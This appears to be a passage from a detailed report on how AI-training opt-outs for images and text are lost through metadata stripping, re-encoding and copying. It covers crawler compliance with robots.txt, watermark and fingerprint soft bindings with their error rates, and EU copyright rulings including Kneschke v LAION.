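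The team also searched the captions and the text visible in the pictures for copyright notices. This raised the total to only 1.22 million, and the three methods found almost entirely different pictures. If the same rate holds across all of CommonPool, about 122 million pictures carry some sign of a copyright claim, and a developer who checked only the captions would miss most of them.

Developers can use existing software to read more of these signals. *datadiligence*, a free tool linked to the opt-out company Spawning, checks X-Robots-Tag headers, C2PA metadata and Spawning's own registry. The C2PA check has to run before re-encoding. The tool's list of supported methods does not include the IPTC Data Mining field, which IPTC's crawler reads in every image it fetches.

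Scrapers that read the field would currently find few refusals on news sites. In July 2026, 46 of 6,766 news images (0.7%) contained it, according to IPTC's *Per-field breakdown*. IPTC attributes the general shortage of metadata to publishers and delivery networks removing it. This field has existed only since 2023, so low use by photographers may be as important a cause of its absence.

### Text and the licences of whole datasets

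Text loses its rights signals when software extracts it from web pages. Suppose a blogger publishes an essay under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. The licence is typically a link in the page's footer, and a training opt-out may be a tag in the page's code. The software keeps the paragraphs and discards the code, menus and footer, which would only add repetitive text to the training dataset, so the essay is copied word for word without the licence or the opt-out.

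Plain text also has no equivalent of XMP where the refusal could be restored. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) notes this limit in its account of a meeting on AI opt-outs that the Internet Architecture Board convened in 2024. A developer who wants to keep the refusal has to store it in a separate column beside the text.

People then copy finished datasets between hosting sites, where licences can disappear again. In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that traces the origins of training data, examined more than 1,800 text datasets. It found that listings on popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%. Each licence covers a whole dataset, so even a correct one may not reflect the terms of every page in the dataset.

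Lee and colleagues read the terms of service of the 50 domains that supply the most pictures to CommonPool. For 47% of the pictures from these domains, the terms specified no licence, often because the domain belonged to a storage or delivery company that didn't own the pictures. The terms prohibited scraping for about 60% of the pictures.

Site owners' wishes also change after collection, but new robots.txt rules have no effect on copies that developers already hold. Between April 2023 and April 2024, robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers grew from almost nothing to cover more than 5% of the text in major training collections and more than a quarter of the text from their most actively maintained domains, according to *terms.txt* (2026).

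When a dataset is a list of image addresses, owners can still withhold their pictures from new users, who have to download them again. If the agency starts sending a noai header today, img2dataset will by default skip the flood picture, even if its address has been on a list since 2022. Deleting or moving the file also prevents new users from downloading it from the listed address. When Lee and colleagues audited the smallest version of CommonPool, they could download only 9.8 million of its 12.8 million pictures.

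### The copy problem

The agency's robots.txt and headers don't cover a newspaper's licensed copy of the flood picture. Participants in the workshop that Nottingham and Krishnan describe raised the same problem for large platforms such as YouTube, where the site administrator controls robots.txt and may not let individual creators express their preferences.

The agency's robots.txt can fail to protect even the file on the agency's own server. Suppose a blog displays the flood picture by linking directly to the agency's copy. Common Crawl checks the blog's robots.txt, fetches the blog's page and records the picture's address. The downloader later requests the picture from the agency. Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* notes that nobody reads the original site's robots.txt in such cases.

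A website's pictures are often hosted on a different domain. Content delivery networks supply 27% of the pictures from CommonPool's 50 largest domains, and website hosting services supply another 19%. A developer who wants to respect robots.txt may therefore find a storage company's file, which doesn't include the website owner's wishes.

Lee and colleagues checked the robots.txt files of these image hosts and found that rules against AI usually target particular companies. Of the pictures whose host's file mentioned OpenAI's GPTBot, 93% were on sites that barred it entirely. Of the pictures whose host's file had a general rule for all bots, only 3.9% were on sites where that rule closed the entire site. The downloader img2dataset doesn't identify itself as GPTBot, so even if it obeyed every rule that applied to it, it could still collect most of these pictures.

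They also found about 314,000 pictures on hosts that completely barred CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, although the list came from Common Crawl. They suggest the owners added the rule after the crawl. The page and the picture may instead have been on different domains, with only the picture's domain barring the crawler. In either case, the picture stayed on the list.

Spawning argues that opt-outs have to apply to the address of each media file, because developers collect the files from those addresses for every new round of training. It says that rechecking robots.txt for each of a billion links would take too much time and computing. This overstates the work, because many pictures share a host and one request covers them all. For CommonPool's largest domains, Lee and colleagues needed about 96,000 robots.txt requests to cover 2.1 million pictures, or one for every 22. In a version of the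 list ten times larger, one request covered about 50 pictures. The saving would be smaller for sites that supply only a few pictures each. The check also wouldn't find the agency's wishes for a copy on someone else's server.

IPTC's approach is to embed the opt-out in the file, but several participants at the 2024 workshop objected that software easily strips it. They also discussed fingerprint registries, but some doubted that these could operate at internet scale.

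### Four signals on one photograph

Suppose the photographer sends out the flood picture with a training prohibition in XMP, a C2PA manifest that repeats the prohibition, and a hidden watermark that identifies her. The agency's robots.txt bars CCBot and img2dataset. A newspaper licenses the picture and publishes a smaller copy through Fastly, whose default settings remove all metadata. A reader shares the newspaper's copy on a social platform, which re-encodes it. A blog displays the agency's original file through a direct link.

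A developer finds all three addresses on a list and runs img2dataset with its default settings.

| Signal | Newspaper's copy | Copy on the social platform | Agency's original, through the blog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training prohibition in XMP | Gone before the download | Gone before the download | Reaches the downloader, presumably lost in re-encoding |
| C2PA manifest | Gone before the download | Gone before the download | Reaches the downloader, presumably lost in re-encoding |
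| Agency's robots.txt | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies, but the downloader has no documented check |
| Hidden watermark | May remain in the pixels | May remain in the pixels | May remain in the pixels |

The dataset now contains three small pictures of the same street. Each has a web address and perhaps a caption, but none has a readable opt-out. The program also stores a hash of each download, but the files contained different bytes, so the hashes don't match and can't be used to identify the pictures as copies of one another.

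Only the watermark could still lead a developer to the photographer, if it survives the shrinking and the developer has a detector for it. img2dataset's documentation does not describe one. The developer could have read the prohibition and the manifest in the agency's original before re-encoding it, but doing so would have been too late for the other two copies.

### Do crawlers obey robots.txt?

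An opt-out that stays in place works only if crawlers respect it. In an early test of seven AI bots, six obeyed robots.txt, as their operators had promised. ByteDance had made no such promise, and its bot, Bytespider, did not obey the file.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) put four versions of robots.txt on one busy website at their institution, each for two weeks. The first had almost no restrictions, the second specified a 30-second wait between requests, the third allowed most bots to visit only one section, and the fourth disallowed everything for those bots except robots.txt itself. For the fourth version, the researchers measured the share of each bot's requests that went to robots.txt.

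| Bot | Operator | Compliance with one section open | Compliance with whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 31% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot | Apple | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 0% | 3% |
| Python-requests | Anyone | 5% | 1% |

Average compliance across all types of bot fell from 62% for the waiting time to 26% for the complete ban, though crawlers that collect AI training data had 77% compliance with the ban. Compliance was only 1% for Python-requests, a general-purpose tool for downloading files by script. This should concern image owners, because developers who download from a public list also use general-purpose software.

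The experiment covered only one website. The researchers identified bots by their self-reported names, so some of the violations under Applebot's name, for instance, may have come from impostors. Of the 47 bots in the final test, 15 never requested robots.txt.

TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 13% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday reports that TollBit's figure rose to 30% in the fourth quarter. TollBit sells publishers a way to charge bots for access, so it profits when they lose faith in robots.txt. Its figures also combine training crawlers with bots that fetch pages to answer a user's question.

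TollBit reported that about 15% of page-fetching agents in Europe reached addresses that robots.txt disallowed in the first half of 2026, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026). The newer figure counts agents instead of requests, covers one continent and leaves out training crawlers, so it doesn't mean that violations have halved since late 2025.

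Even if every bot complied with blocking requests, only sites that block the right bots would be protected. IPTC tracks 63 AI and scraping bots, and about half of the news publishers it examined block none of them. Of the publishers that block GPTBot, 14% don't block ClaudeBot.

### Blocking crawlers at the network

A delivery network can enforce a refusal as well as publish it. It receives every request for the agency's pictures before the agency's server does, so it can check the sender's IP address, the bot's declared name and its pattern of behaviour, and return an error message instead of the picture. Blocking requires no metadata in the file, so it works equally well when the network has stripped the metadata. It also stops downloaders that never read robots.txt, provided the network recognises them.

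TollBit counted a 336% increase in sites blocking or redirecting AI bots over the year to mid-2025. Cloudflare delivered about a third of the news images in IPTC's November 2026 sample, so a change in its settings could affect many publishers at once.

Scrapers can respond to blocking by disguising themselves as human visitors or by changing internet addresses, which Kim and colleagues say is easy. If a company uses one crawler for both search and AI training, blocking it may also remove the publisher's site from search results. According to *terms.txt*, Cloudflare says small sites must choose between allowing AI training and losing discoverability.

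Cloudflare has tried to separate the two uses with a Content-Signal line in the robots.txt files it manages for customers. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) explains that the line lets a site set separate preferences for search, for AI input (such as supplying a chatbot with material for an answer) and for AI training. A site can accept a crawler for search and refuse it for training, but Cloudflare can't see how the crawler's owner uses the picture afterwards, so the refusal again depends on voluntary compliance.

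Like robots.txt, network blocking covers only the site that uses it. The agency can block scrapers on its own site, but the newspaper has to block them on its site too, and neither controls the social platform. If the newspaper doesn't block scrapers, they can still collect its copy of the flood picture, from which Fastly has already removed the photographer's opt-out.

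## Watermarks, fingerprints and other ways to recover a lost signal

Once a platform or scraper has deleted the flood picture's metadata, anyone trying to trace the photographer has only the picture itself to work from. C2PA's soft bindings use a watermark or a fingerprint to find a copy of the lost manifest in an online repository.

### One lookup, step by step

The agency has to prepare for the lookup before it publishes. Its software hides an identifier, say 48213, in the pixels. It then builds the manifest, which now includes a soft-binding assertion with the identifier and the name of the watermarking method. The watermark has to come first because changing the pixels would break a hard binding computed earlier. The software then signs the manifest, embeds it in the file and stores a second copy in a repository.

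A social platform shrinks the picture and drops the manifest. A reader saves the small copy and opens it in a checking tool, which then works through these steps:

1. It looks for a manifest in the file and finds none.
2. It runs a watermark detector on the pixels, which returns 48213.
3. It sends that number and the method's name to the repository, through an interface that C2PA has standardised.
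4. The repository returns the stored manifest.
5. The tool confirms that the signature is valid, then finds that the hard binding doesn't match, because the platform resized the picture.
6. It shows the reader the caption, the credit and, if the manifest contains one, a thumbnail of the original to compare by eye.

With a fingerprint, the tool in step 2 computes a code from the picture, and the repository searches for the most similar code it holds. The agency doesn't have to alter the picture, so it can also register photographs it published years ago, whereas a watermark protects only copies made after someone embedded it.

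The tool also has to run the right detector. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) reports that C2PA's list of soft-binding methods contained 44 watermarks and nine fingerprints in September 2026. A tool that supports only a few of these methods will miss pictures that rely on the others.

### How software writes and reads a watermark

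Before generative AI, photo agencies were already watermarking news pictures to identify their source (Fernandez, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, 2025). Most newer systems use one neural network, the encoder, to make small changes to the pixels and another, the decoder, to look for them. Developers train the two together on compressed, resized or otherwise altered pictures, and penalise the networks when the decoder misses a mark or the changes become visible.

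Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) explain in *SynthID-Image* that Google adds its watermark after a model has finished the picture, so one system can serve all the company's image generators. The main difficulty is that a longer identifier or a sturdier mark requires larger changes to the pixels, which viewers are more likely to notice. Nearly uniform images, such as simple logos, have few places to hide a mark, and the team suggests leaving some of them unmarked.

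The hidden message is called the payload. SynthID-O, the version that Google offers to partners, carries 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel image. AudioSeal, an open system for sound, carries only 16 bits, enough for 65,536 identifiers. A large music library would run out of them. When Kazempourradi and his co-authors assigned random AudioSeal identifiers to 200 recordings, two received the same one.

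A decoder returns a string of bits even from a picture that nobody has marked, so the operator needs a rule for deciding when a mark is present. If each bit from an unmarked picture behaves like a coin toss, the probability that at least k of n bits match a given identifier by chance is

P(k, n) = [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of n. Kazempourradi and colleagues set k so that this probability was at most one in a million. For PixelSeal, a 256-bit image watermark from Meta, that required 167 matching bits, compared with the 128 expected by chance.

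This threshold works for an agency checking whether a picture is its own, but not for a lookup, where nobody knows which identifier to expect. If a repository compared an unmarked picture with 10 million registered identifiers at this threshold, it would find about six false matches. Requiring 200 matching bits instead would make a chance match extremely unlikely, even among that many identifiers. Ordinary compressed copies should still pass, since they keep about 253 of the 256 bits.

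That calculation depends on the coin-toss assumption. Gowal and colleagues reject it, citing evidence that the bits usually don't behave like fair coins. They instead set SynthID's threshold by running the detector on a large set of real unmarked images. In the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, PixelSeal's results closely followed the coin-toss pattern, but the benchmark included only 85 unmarked images, too few to confirm a one-in-a-million error rate.

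The rule for deciding whether a watermark is present can matter more than the watermark itself. TrustMark, an open system from Adobe, has its own detector, which reports a watermark whenever error correction succeeds. In the benchmark, the detectors for its four variants reported watermarks in 6% to 15% of unmarked images. These false positives should rarely cause trouble in a lookup, because a random identifier is very unlikely to be in the registry. They would be a serious fault in a tool that only reports whether a watermark is present.

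Google compared SynthID-O with its rivals at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Fernandez cites an estimate that people shared 3.2 billion images online every day in 2020. If nearly all of those were unmarked, a detector with that error rate would wrongly flag about 3.2 million images a day. A platform that labels images automatically would need a much lower false-positive rate, so it would miss more real watermarks.

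### How much compression and resizing a watermark can take

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 30 kinds of everyday image changes, including compression, rotation, filters and overlaid text. It missed fewer watermarks on average than any other system tested, including TrustMark, and human raters noticed fewer flaws in its images. Google was testing its own product, and outsiders can't easily repeat the test because the model is available only through partnerships.

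Kazempourradi and colleagues work for Original Pictures Technologies, but they tested other developers' freely available systems. They applied 14 changes to each of 85 images. One change was JPEG compression at quality 75, a common setting on sharing sites.

| Watermark | Transmitted bits | Bits correct after JPEG | Whole identifier correct after JPEG | Whole identifier correct, average of all 14 changes |
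|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelSeal, weak setting | 256 | 98.8% | 32% | 25% |
| PixelSeal, default | 256 | 99.8% | 77% | 59% |
| Video Seal, default | 256 | 99.7% | 66% | 51% |
| TrustMark-Q, default | 100 | 99.9% | 100% | 85% |

Every system looks nearly perfect in the third column, but a single wrong bit changes the identifier. At PixelSeal's weak setting, compressed pictures have about three wrong bits on average, and only a third have a fully correct identifier. TrustMark avoids this by using 35 of its 100 bits to correct errors and another four to record the version, which leaves 61 for the identifier. With PixelSeal, a repository would have to search for the nearest registered identifier instead of an exact match.

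Cropping damages watermarks more than compression does. When the team kept only the central half of each picture's width and height, TrustMark and Video Seal recovered the watermark's bits no more accurately than chance. PixelSeal's weak setting still recovered 83% of the bits correctly, and WAM, which is designed to find marks in parts of a picture, recovered 96%. A newspaper that crops the flood picture to a single rescue boat could therefore accidentally destroy the agency's watermark.

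All the systems in the table survived resizing, but the tests never shrank a picture below half its width and height. Facebook would shrink the flood picture from 4,000 pixels wide to 720, and img2dataset would shrink it to 256. Small pictures were already the hardest for most of the newer systems, because there are fewer pixels to hold each hidden bit. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that a watermark would reach an AI training set intact.

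Tests on sound and video gave similar results. AudioSeal's main version kept 99.7% of its bits after MP3 compression at 128 kilobits per second. Its streaming version did as well on that test but lost the mark completely when the team reduced the recording to telephone quality. For video, PixelSeal and Video Seal worked well on average at their default strength, but each performed poorly on one of the six test clips. The team also found that the same video could yield different bits on two computers because their processors converted colours differently.

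There is less evidence from real platforms. In the September 2026 test of 17 AI files by Rijsbosch and colleagues, the signals that survived upload were mainly SynthID and others that Google's and OpenAI's tools could read. *Stego Battlefield* (2026) studied hidden messages rather than provenance watermarks. It recovered the messages from images downloaded from X and Instagram but not from Facebook, which compressed the images more heavily. Nemecek and colleagues simulated social media processing by shrinking pictures to 75% of their size, compressing them and enlarging them again. They could still detect PixelSeal's watermark in all 500 pictures, though they required only 75% of its bits to be correct.

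### Fingerprints and the International Standard Content Code

The usual fingerprint is a perceptual hash. One of the simplest methods shrinks the picture to a small grid of grey squares, then writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one. A simplified grid of eight squares shows how this works on the flood picture and a compressed copy.

| | Brightness of the eight squares | Average | Code |
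|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200, 190, 60, 50, 180, 70, 40, 106 | 112 | 11001000 |
| Compressed copy | 197, 188, 63, 52, 176, 72, 44, 114 | 113 | 11001001 |

Every brightness value has changed, but the codes differ in only one place. The software counts the differing bits and reports a match if the number is below a chosen limit.

Better methods describe the picture as a combination of light and dark waves and keep only the broad ones, since compression mostly damages fine detail. Meta's PDQ does this on a 64 by 64 grid and produces a 256-bit fingerprint. The International Standard Content Code (ISCC), standardized as ISO 24138, trims plain borders, reduces the picture to a 32 by 32 grid and normally produces 64 bits. It has separate methods for sound and video.

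Of the nine fingerprints on C2PA's list, ISCC is the only open standard that covers several kinds of media. Most of the others are proprietary services. A photographer can compute a picture's ISCC code with free software, and an AI developer can compute a code for each downloaded picture and compare it with the photographer's, without asking a company for access.

Watermarks and fingerprints can interfere with each other. In the benchmark, embedding a watermark changed the ISCC code of 62% of images too much to match the original. If the agency registers the flood picture's code before adding the watermark, a search may fail to match the published picture to its registry entry. The agency should therefore compute the code from the watermarked version.

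### Matching billions of pictures

Suppose an AI developer compares 5 billion images, slightly fewer than LAION-5B lists, with a registry of 10 million works whose owners have refused AI training. That requires 50 quadrillion comparisons. If one comparison in a trillion produces a false match, the search will produce 50,000 of them. The same calculation would apply to the registry proposed in the EU.

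The result depends heavily on the error rate:

| False matches per comparison | False matches in total | False matches per image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 5 billion | 1 |
| 1 in 100 million | 500 million | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in a trillion | 50,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Kazempourradi and colleagues used the first rate as their main target because their registry held only about 99,000 images. The second was the lowest rate their test data could measure. A method that performed well in their test may not reach a rate of one in a trillion, which is 10,000 times lower than anything they measured.

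A stricter limit reduces false matches but misses more of the copies that have been changed extensively. If the bits of a 64-bit code were random, allowing ten of them to differ would produce a false match in about one comparison in 100 million, and allowing five would produce fewer than one in a trillion. The fingerprints of real pictures are less varied than random codes. Two photographers standing side by side at the flood could take pictures with almost the same fingerprint, and each would appear to own the other's work. In the benchmark, most false matches came from near-identical photographs in a product catalogue.

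The benchmark tested fingerprints on pictures altered in 35 ways, some of them severe, such as rotation or pasting the picture into another one. Even at the loosest rate in the table, the best methods found only 75.5% of the altered copies, and their developers had trained them on data that can't be used commercially. The best method with a fully permissive licence, Meta's DINOv2, found 65%. When the team combined watermarks and fingerprints, at least one of the two worked on 69% of the copies in that experiment.

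Whether 50,000 false matches are acceptable depends on the purpose of the search. A developer who discards every matching picture would lose only 0.001% of the dataset by mistake. If the developer had to pay a licence fee or credit an owner for each match, someone would need to check the matches. At one minute per picture, checking 50,000 would take about 830 hours. Fingerprints are therefore better suited to honouring opt-outs than to deciding who owns a picture.

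Google looked into identifying its own AI images by requiring both the right watermark and a match to a stored fingerprint. Gowal and colleagues note that false matches increase as the database grows, and suggest deleting fingerprints after a set period. Deletion would not suit photographers, who need their entries to last as long as their copyright.

### How much confidence a recovered manifest deserves

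Young and colleagues at Microsoft asked which combinations of these signals would justify telling the public where a file came from. They assumed that a company creates an image on its own secure servers and gives it a signed manifest, a watermark and a stored fingerprint. They identified 60 combinations of results that a checker might find after ordinary changes or an attack. Only 20 support high confidence, and all 20 depend on one of the first two findings in this table.

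| What the checker finds | Confidence |
|---|---|
| A valid manifest in the file, with a matching hash | High |
| A watermark that leads to a stored manifest, with a matching hash | High |
| A watermark that leads to a stored manifest, but the hash doesn't match | Low |
| Only a fingerprint match | Lowest |

The small copy of the flood picture falls in the third row. Its watermark leads to the right manifest, but the hash can't match because the platform resized the picture. The second row applies only when an intermediary has removed the manifest and left the rest of the file unchanged, which is unusual on social platforms. For most shared pictures, a soft binding can recover the history but can't prove that nobody has altered the image since.

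The researchers recommend that public checking tools show only high-confidence results, or at least separate them clearly from weaker ones. They would reserve weaker matches for investigators, who can compare the pictures and look for other evidence. They see fingerprints mainly as an aid to this manual work, because different pictures can share a fingerprint and storage is expensive.

Hiding all low-confidence results would discard much of the value of soft bindings. A reader who sees the recovered thumbnail beside the small copy can tell whether they show the same street, though not whether someone has changed a detail. A tool could present the match as a probable original and let the reader compare the two. Hiding the match makes more sense in a busy feed, where people see a badge and don't stop to compare.

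A camera that signs pictures offline stores its own signing key, and the camera's owner can tamper with it. In their report, Young and colleagues therefore don't consider high-confidence results feasible for such pictures unless the camera has secure hardware to protect the key.

### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

A checker that reads both the manifest and the watermark may find that they contradict each other. Nemecek and colleagues demonstrated this in March 2026 with a valid manifest that mentioned only human editing and a watermark that indicated AI generation. They knew of no verification service in use that compared the two results.

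The researchers then tested a joint check, which compares the manifest's account of the picture's origin with the watermark. It sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, including 1,500 that they had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. The test used one watermark whose payload they knew and manifests they had signed themselves. A real service would have to support many watermarks, some of which only their owners can read.

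A contradiction between signals doesn't show which one is wrong, or that anyone meant to deceive. If a photographer removes a speck of dust with an AI tool that watermarks its output, a real photograph will carry an AI watermark. Young and colleagues warn that a tool that reads only the watermark could then present the photograph as AI-made. They recommend showing where the picture was edited, with a thumbnail of the earlier version, so viewers can judge whether the edit matters.

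### Who controls the detectors and repositories

Anyone can check a C2PA signature with a public key, which can't be used to sign anything. Watermarks don't separate checking from marking in this way, so someone who has the detector may learn to remove the mark or add it to other pictures. Companies therefore keep their detectors private or share them only with selected partners. Young and colleagues want extra safeguards even when the public can only submit pictures to a detector, because attackers can learn from the results.

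*On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) found that no existing watermark survives ordinary changes, resists forgery and can be checked by anyone. It proved that a system with all three properties is possible in theory. The signer would compute a fingerprint of the picture, sign it, and hide both the fingerprint and the signature in the pixels. A checker would verify the signature with a public key and compare the hidden fingerprint with the picture. This fails in practice because attackers can make two different pictures produce matching fingerprints, and the researchers don't expect a solution without a major advance in deep learning.

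For now, people who want to check a watermark usually depend on the company that runs it. In October 2025, Google's verification service for SynthID was open only to trusted testers, though by September 2026 Rijsbosch and colleagues could check their files with Gemini. That is enough for a reader with one suspicious picture, but an AI developer with 5 billion images would need to run a detector in bulk and get permission from the owner of every watermark that isn't open.

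Young and colleagues say it is still unclear whether manifests should go into one central repository or many separate ones. With separate repositories, a checking tool has to know where to send each identifier, and a repository's manifests become unreachable if its operator closes. A central repository would be easier to search, but its operator would hold records about many people's pictures and could see which ones others were checking.

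A lookup can also undo a deliberate deletion. Suppose the agency removes the flood picture's location to protect a source, but the repository still holds the camera's original manifest. Anyone could then use the watermark to find that manifest and read the location. The agency has to delete or redact the stored copy too, so it needs a repository that allows this.

A private photograph's fingerprint may also disclose part of its content to anyone who can read the manifest. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite research that reconstructed recognisable images from fingerprints produced by PDQ and by PhotoDNA, a Microsoft system for finding known images of child abuse.

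The privacy risk is greater if the hidden identifier refers to a person. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (Guan, Arosemena and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI image generators embed a signed code that can be traced to the user who made the picture. Investigators would decode it only after a classifier had flagged the image and its caption as harmful. The code could help identify someone who uses AI images for harassment, but it could also identify a political satirist. The user's protection would depend on the classifier and on whoever controls the decoding. Recovering a credit or an opt-out requires only an identifier for the picture.

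### Images that never had a mark

None of these methods can find a watermark that nobody embedded. People can run open image models on their own computers, where no company adds a mark to the output, and many commercial services don't add one either. An audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, cited by Nemecek and colleagues, found that 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking and 18% used C2PA or a similar standard. Laws that require marks may raise these figures among companies but are harder to enforce against individuals running a model at home.

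SynthID matters despite these gaps because Google's output is so large. It had marked over ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that by Google's 2026 developer conference, the company put the total at more than 100 billion items and was extending SynthID to OpenAI, ElevenLabs and Kakao. A detector that covers several large companies can identify many of the AI images people make casually, but people who want to deceive can still use a model that doesn't add a watermark.

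Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, argue that watermarks are better for measuring how much AI content a platform carries than for judging single files. They compare this to testing wastewater for a disease instead of testing each resident. Suppose a detector finds marks in 1,200 of 10,000 randomly chosen posts and is known to miss one mark in five. Then about 1,500 of the posts, or 15%, contain marked AI content, though nobody can tell which 300 the detector missed.

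An estimate like this is still a minimum, since it leaves out content made with unmarked models. The researchers think those models produce little compared with the major companies' models. That may be true of a platform as a whole but not of its most deceptive posts. The method also requires a representative sample, which outsiders can rarely get without the platform's help. A regulator could use it to see whether AI content is increasing, but it would not help a photographer whose opt-out has disappeared, because she needs a developer to recognise her particular picture.

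## What lost metadata means for opting out of AI training

EU law allows people to copy works for text and data mining, which probably includes much AI training, unless the rightsholder has objected in a suitable form. The photographer wrote her objection into the flood picture's metadata, but the newspaper's delivery network removed it from the copy that a scraper later collected. No court appears to have ruled on whether her objection still applies to that copy.

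### The opt-out rule and the AI Act

Article 4 of the 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market creates the exception for text and data mining, which the directive defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. The exception applies only if the work is lawfully accessible and the rightsholder has not expressly reserved its use in an appropriate manner, "such as machine-readable means" for works online. A developer who wants to mine a reserved work needs permission, as the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) explains. Article 3 contains a separate exception for scientific research, which rightsholders cannot opt out of.

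Since August 2025, Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must enable them to identify and respect reservations of rights, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". This is a regulatory duty, which the Commission's AI Office enforces, so a provider could breach it by having an inadequate policy without infringing the copyright in any particular picture.

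A voluntary code of practice gives more detail in its Measure 1.3, which the think tank Open Future reproduces in *Stakeholder's consultation and call for expression of interest* (2026), its response to a Commission questionnaire. Companies that sign the code commit to using crawlers that obey robots.txt. They also commit to respecting other machine-readable protocols, including "asset-based or location-based metadata", if a European or international standards body has adopted them, or if they are technically workable, widely adopted by rightsholders and generally agreed in discussions at EU level.

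These commitments cover crawlers that a company runs or has others run on its behalf. The code says only that copyright law still applies when the company obtains a finished collection of pictures from someone else. It doesn't say how the company should look for reservations that the collector may have lost.

The photographer would also struggle to find out that a developer had used her picture. Providers must publish a summary of their training data that includes the top 10% of the domains they scraped, or less for small companies. If the summary names the newspaper's domain, she can suspect that the flood picture was in the dataset. But she is unlikely to think to check for a stranger's blog with a copy.

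### The LAION case

Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer, sued LAION for downloading one of his photographs. In the second half of 2021, LAION's software fetched a preview of the photograph from a stock agency's website and checked whether the picture matched its description. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), which reproduces a court press release in English, says the agency's site prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* reports that the prohibition was written as an ordinary sentence in the agency's terms of service and the website's source code.

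The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024 under Germany's version of the research exception. It held that creating a dataset to give away is non-commercial even if companies later use it, according to the translation of the judgment in Pesch (2025), *The case of LAION*. The court did not need to decide whether the general mining exception also applied, as a summary by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property body, notes, but its comments leaned towards accepting the agency's sentence as a valid opt-out.

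The Higher Regional Court took the opposite view in December 2025. It held that both exceptions covered LAION's copying, and that Kneschke had not shown that software could read the agency's sentence in 2021. The same sentence might count as machine-readable in a case about more recent scraping, because language models can now interpret terms of service. According to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright*, the court also accepted that an agency's reservation can in principle protect the photographer it represents.

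The appeal court did not decide whether training a generative model is text and data mining. *Robert Kneschke v LAION* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the court considered an answer unnecessary because checking a picture against its description already counted as mining. The court also had no reason to consider stripped metadata, since the agency's refusal was on the same website as the picture.

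The research exception has no opt-out, so a training prohibition would not have stopped LAION even if it had been preserved. But LAION publishes only the images' addresses, so a company that downloads the images makes its own copies. Unless the company qualifies as a research organisation, it has to rely on the general exception, which requires it to respect opt-outs.

Kneschke appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which heard the case on 3 September 2026. His lawyer argued that comparing one picture with one description is not data mining, because mining involves large amounts of data. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining. According to an AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, said the download was a reproduction but that the court might have to ask the EU's Court of Justice whether an exception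 allowed it. The German court is due to announce its decision on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

### The opinion in Like Company v Google

The Court of Justice already has one case about generative AI before it. Like Company, a Hungarian news publisher, sued Google because its Gemini chatbot used the publisher's articles to answer questions. A Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two of them about training. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, recommended that it decline to answer those two.

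Advocate General Szpunar found no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the articles, and he did not consider training an "online use" of a press publication, the use that the publisher's right covers. He nevertheless added that the mining exception generally permits training, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional.

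The opinion doesn't bind the Court, and many governments have taken a different view. In a 2024 survey by the Council of the European Union, most respondents said using copyrighted works for AI training goes beyond the mining exception. If they are right, a developer needs permission whether or not the copyright holder has opted out, and a stripped opt-out matters much less.

Neither the press release nor the headings in the opinion's contents list mention how owners must reserve their rights. If the Court follows Szpunar's advice, it won't answer the training questions, although the Commission had told Parliament to expect a ruling on Article 4 from this case. A referral from the German court could then be the next opportunity for the Court to answer them.

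| Ruling or opinion | What it says about training data | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg Regional Court, September 2024 | The research exception covered LAION's copying | Whether the general exception also applied |
| Hamburg Higher Regional Court, December 2025 | Both exceptions covered the copying; Kneschke had not shown that the opt-out was machine-readable in 2021 | Whether model training is mining; the effect of a stripped opt-out |
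| Advocate General Szpunar, November 2026 | The mining exception generally permits training, but the Court should not rule on this here | The Court's own answer; the effect of a stripped opt-out |

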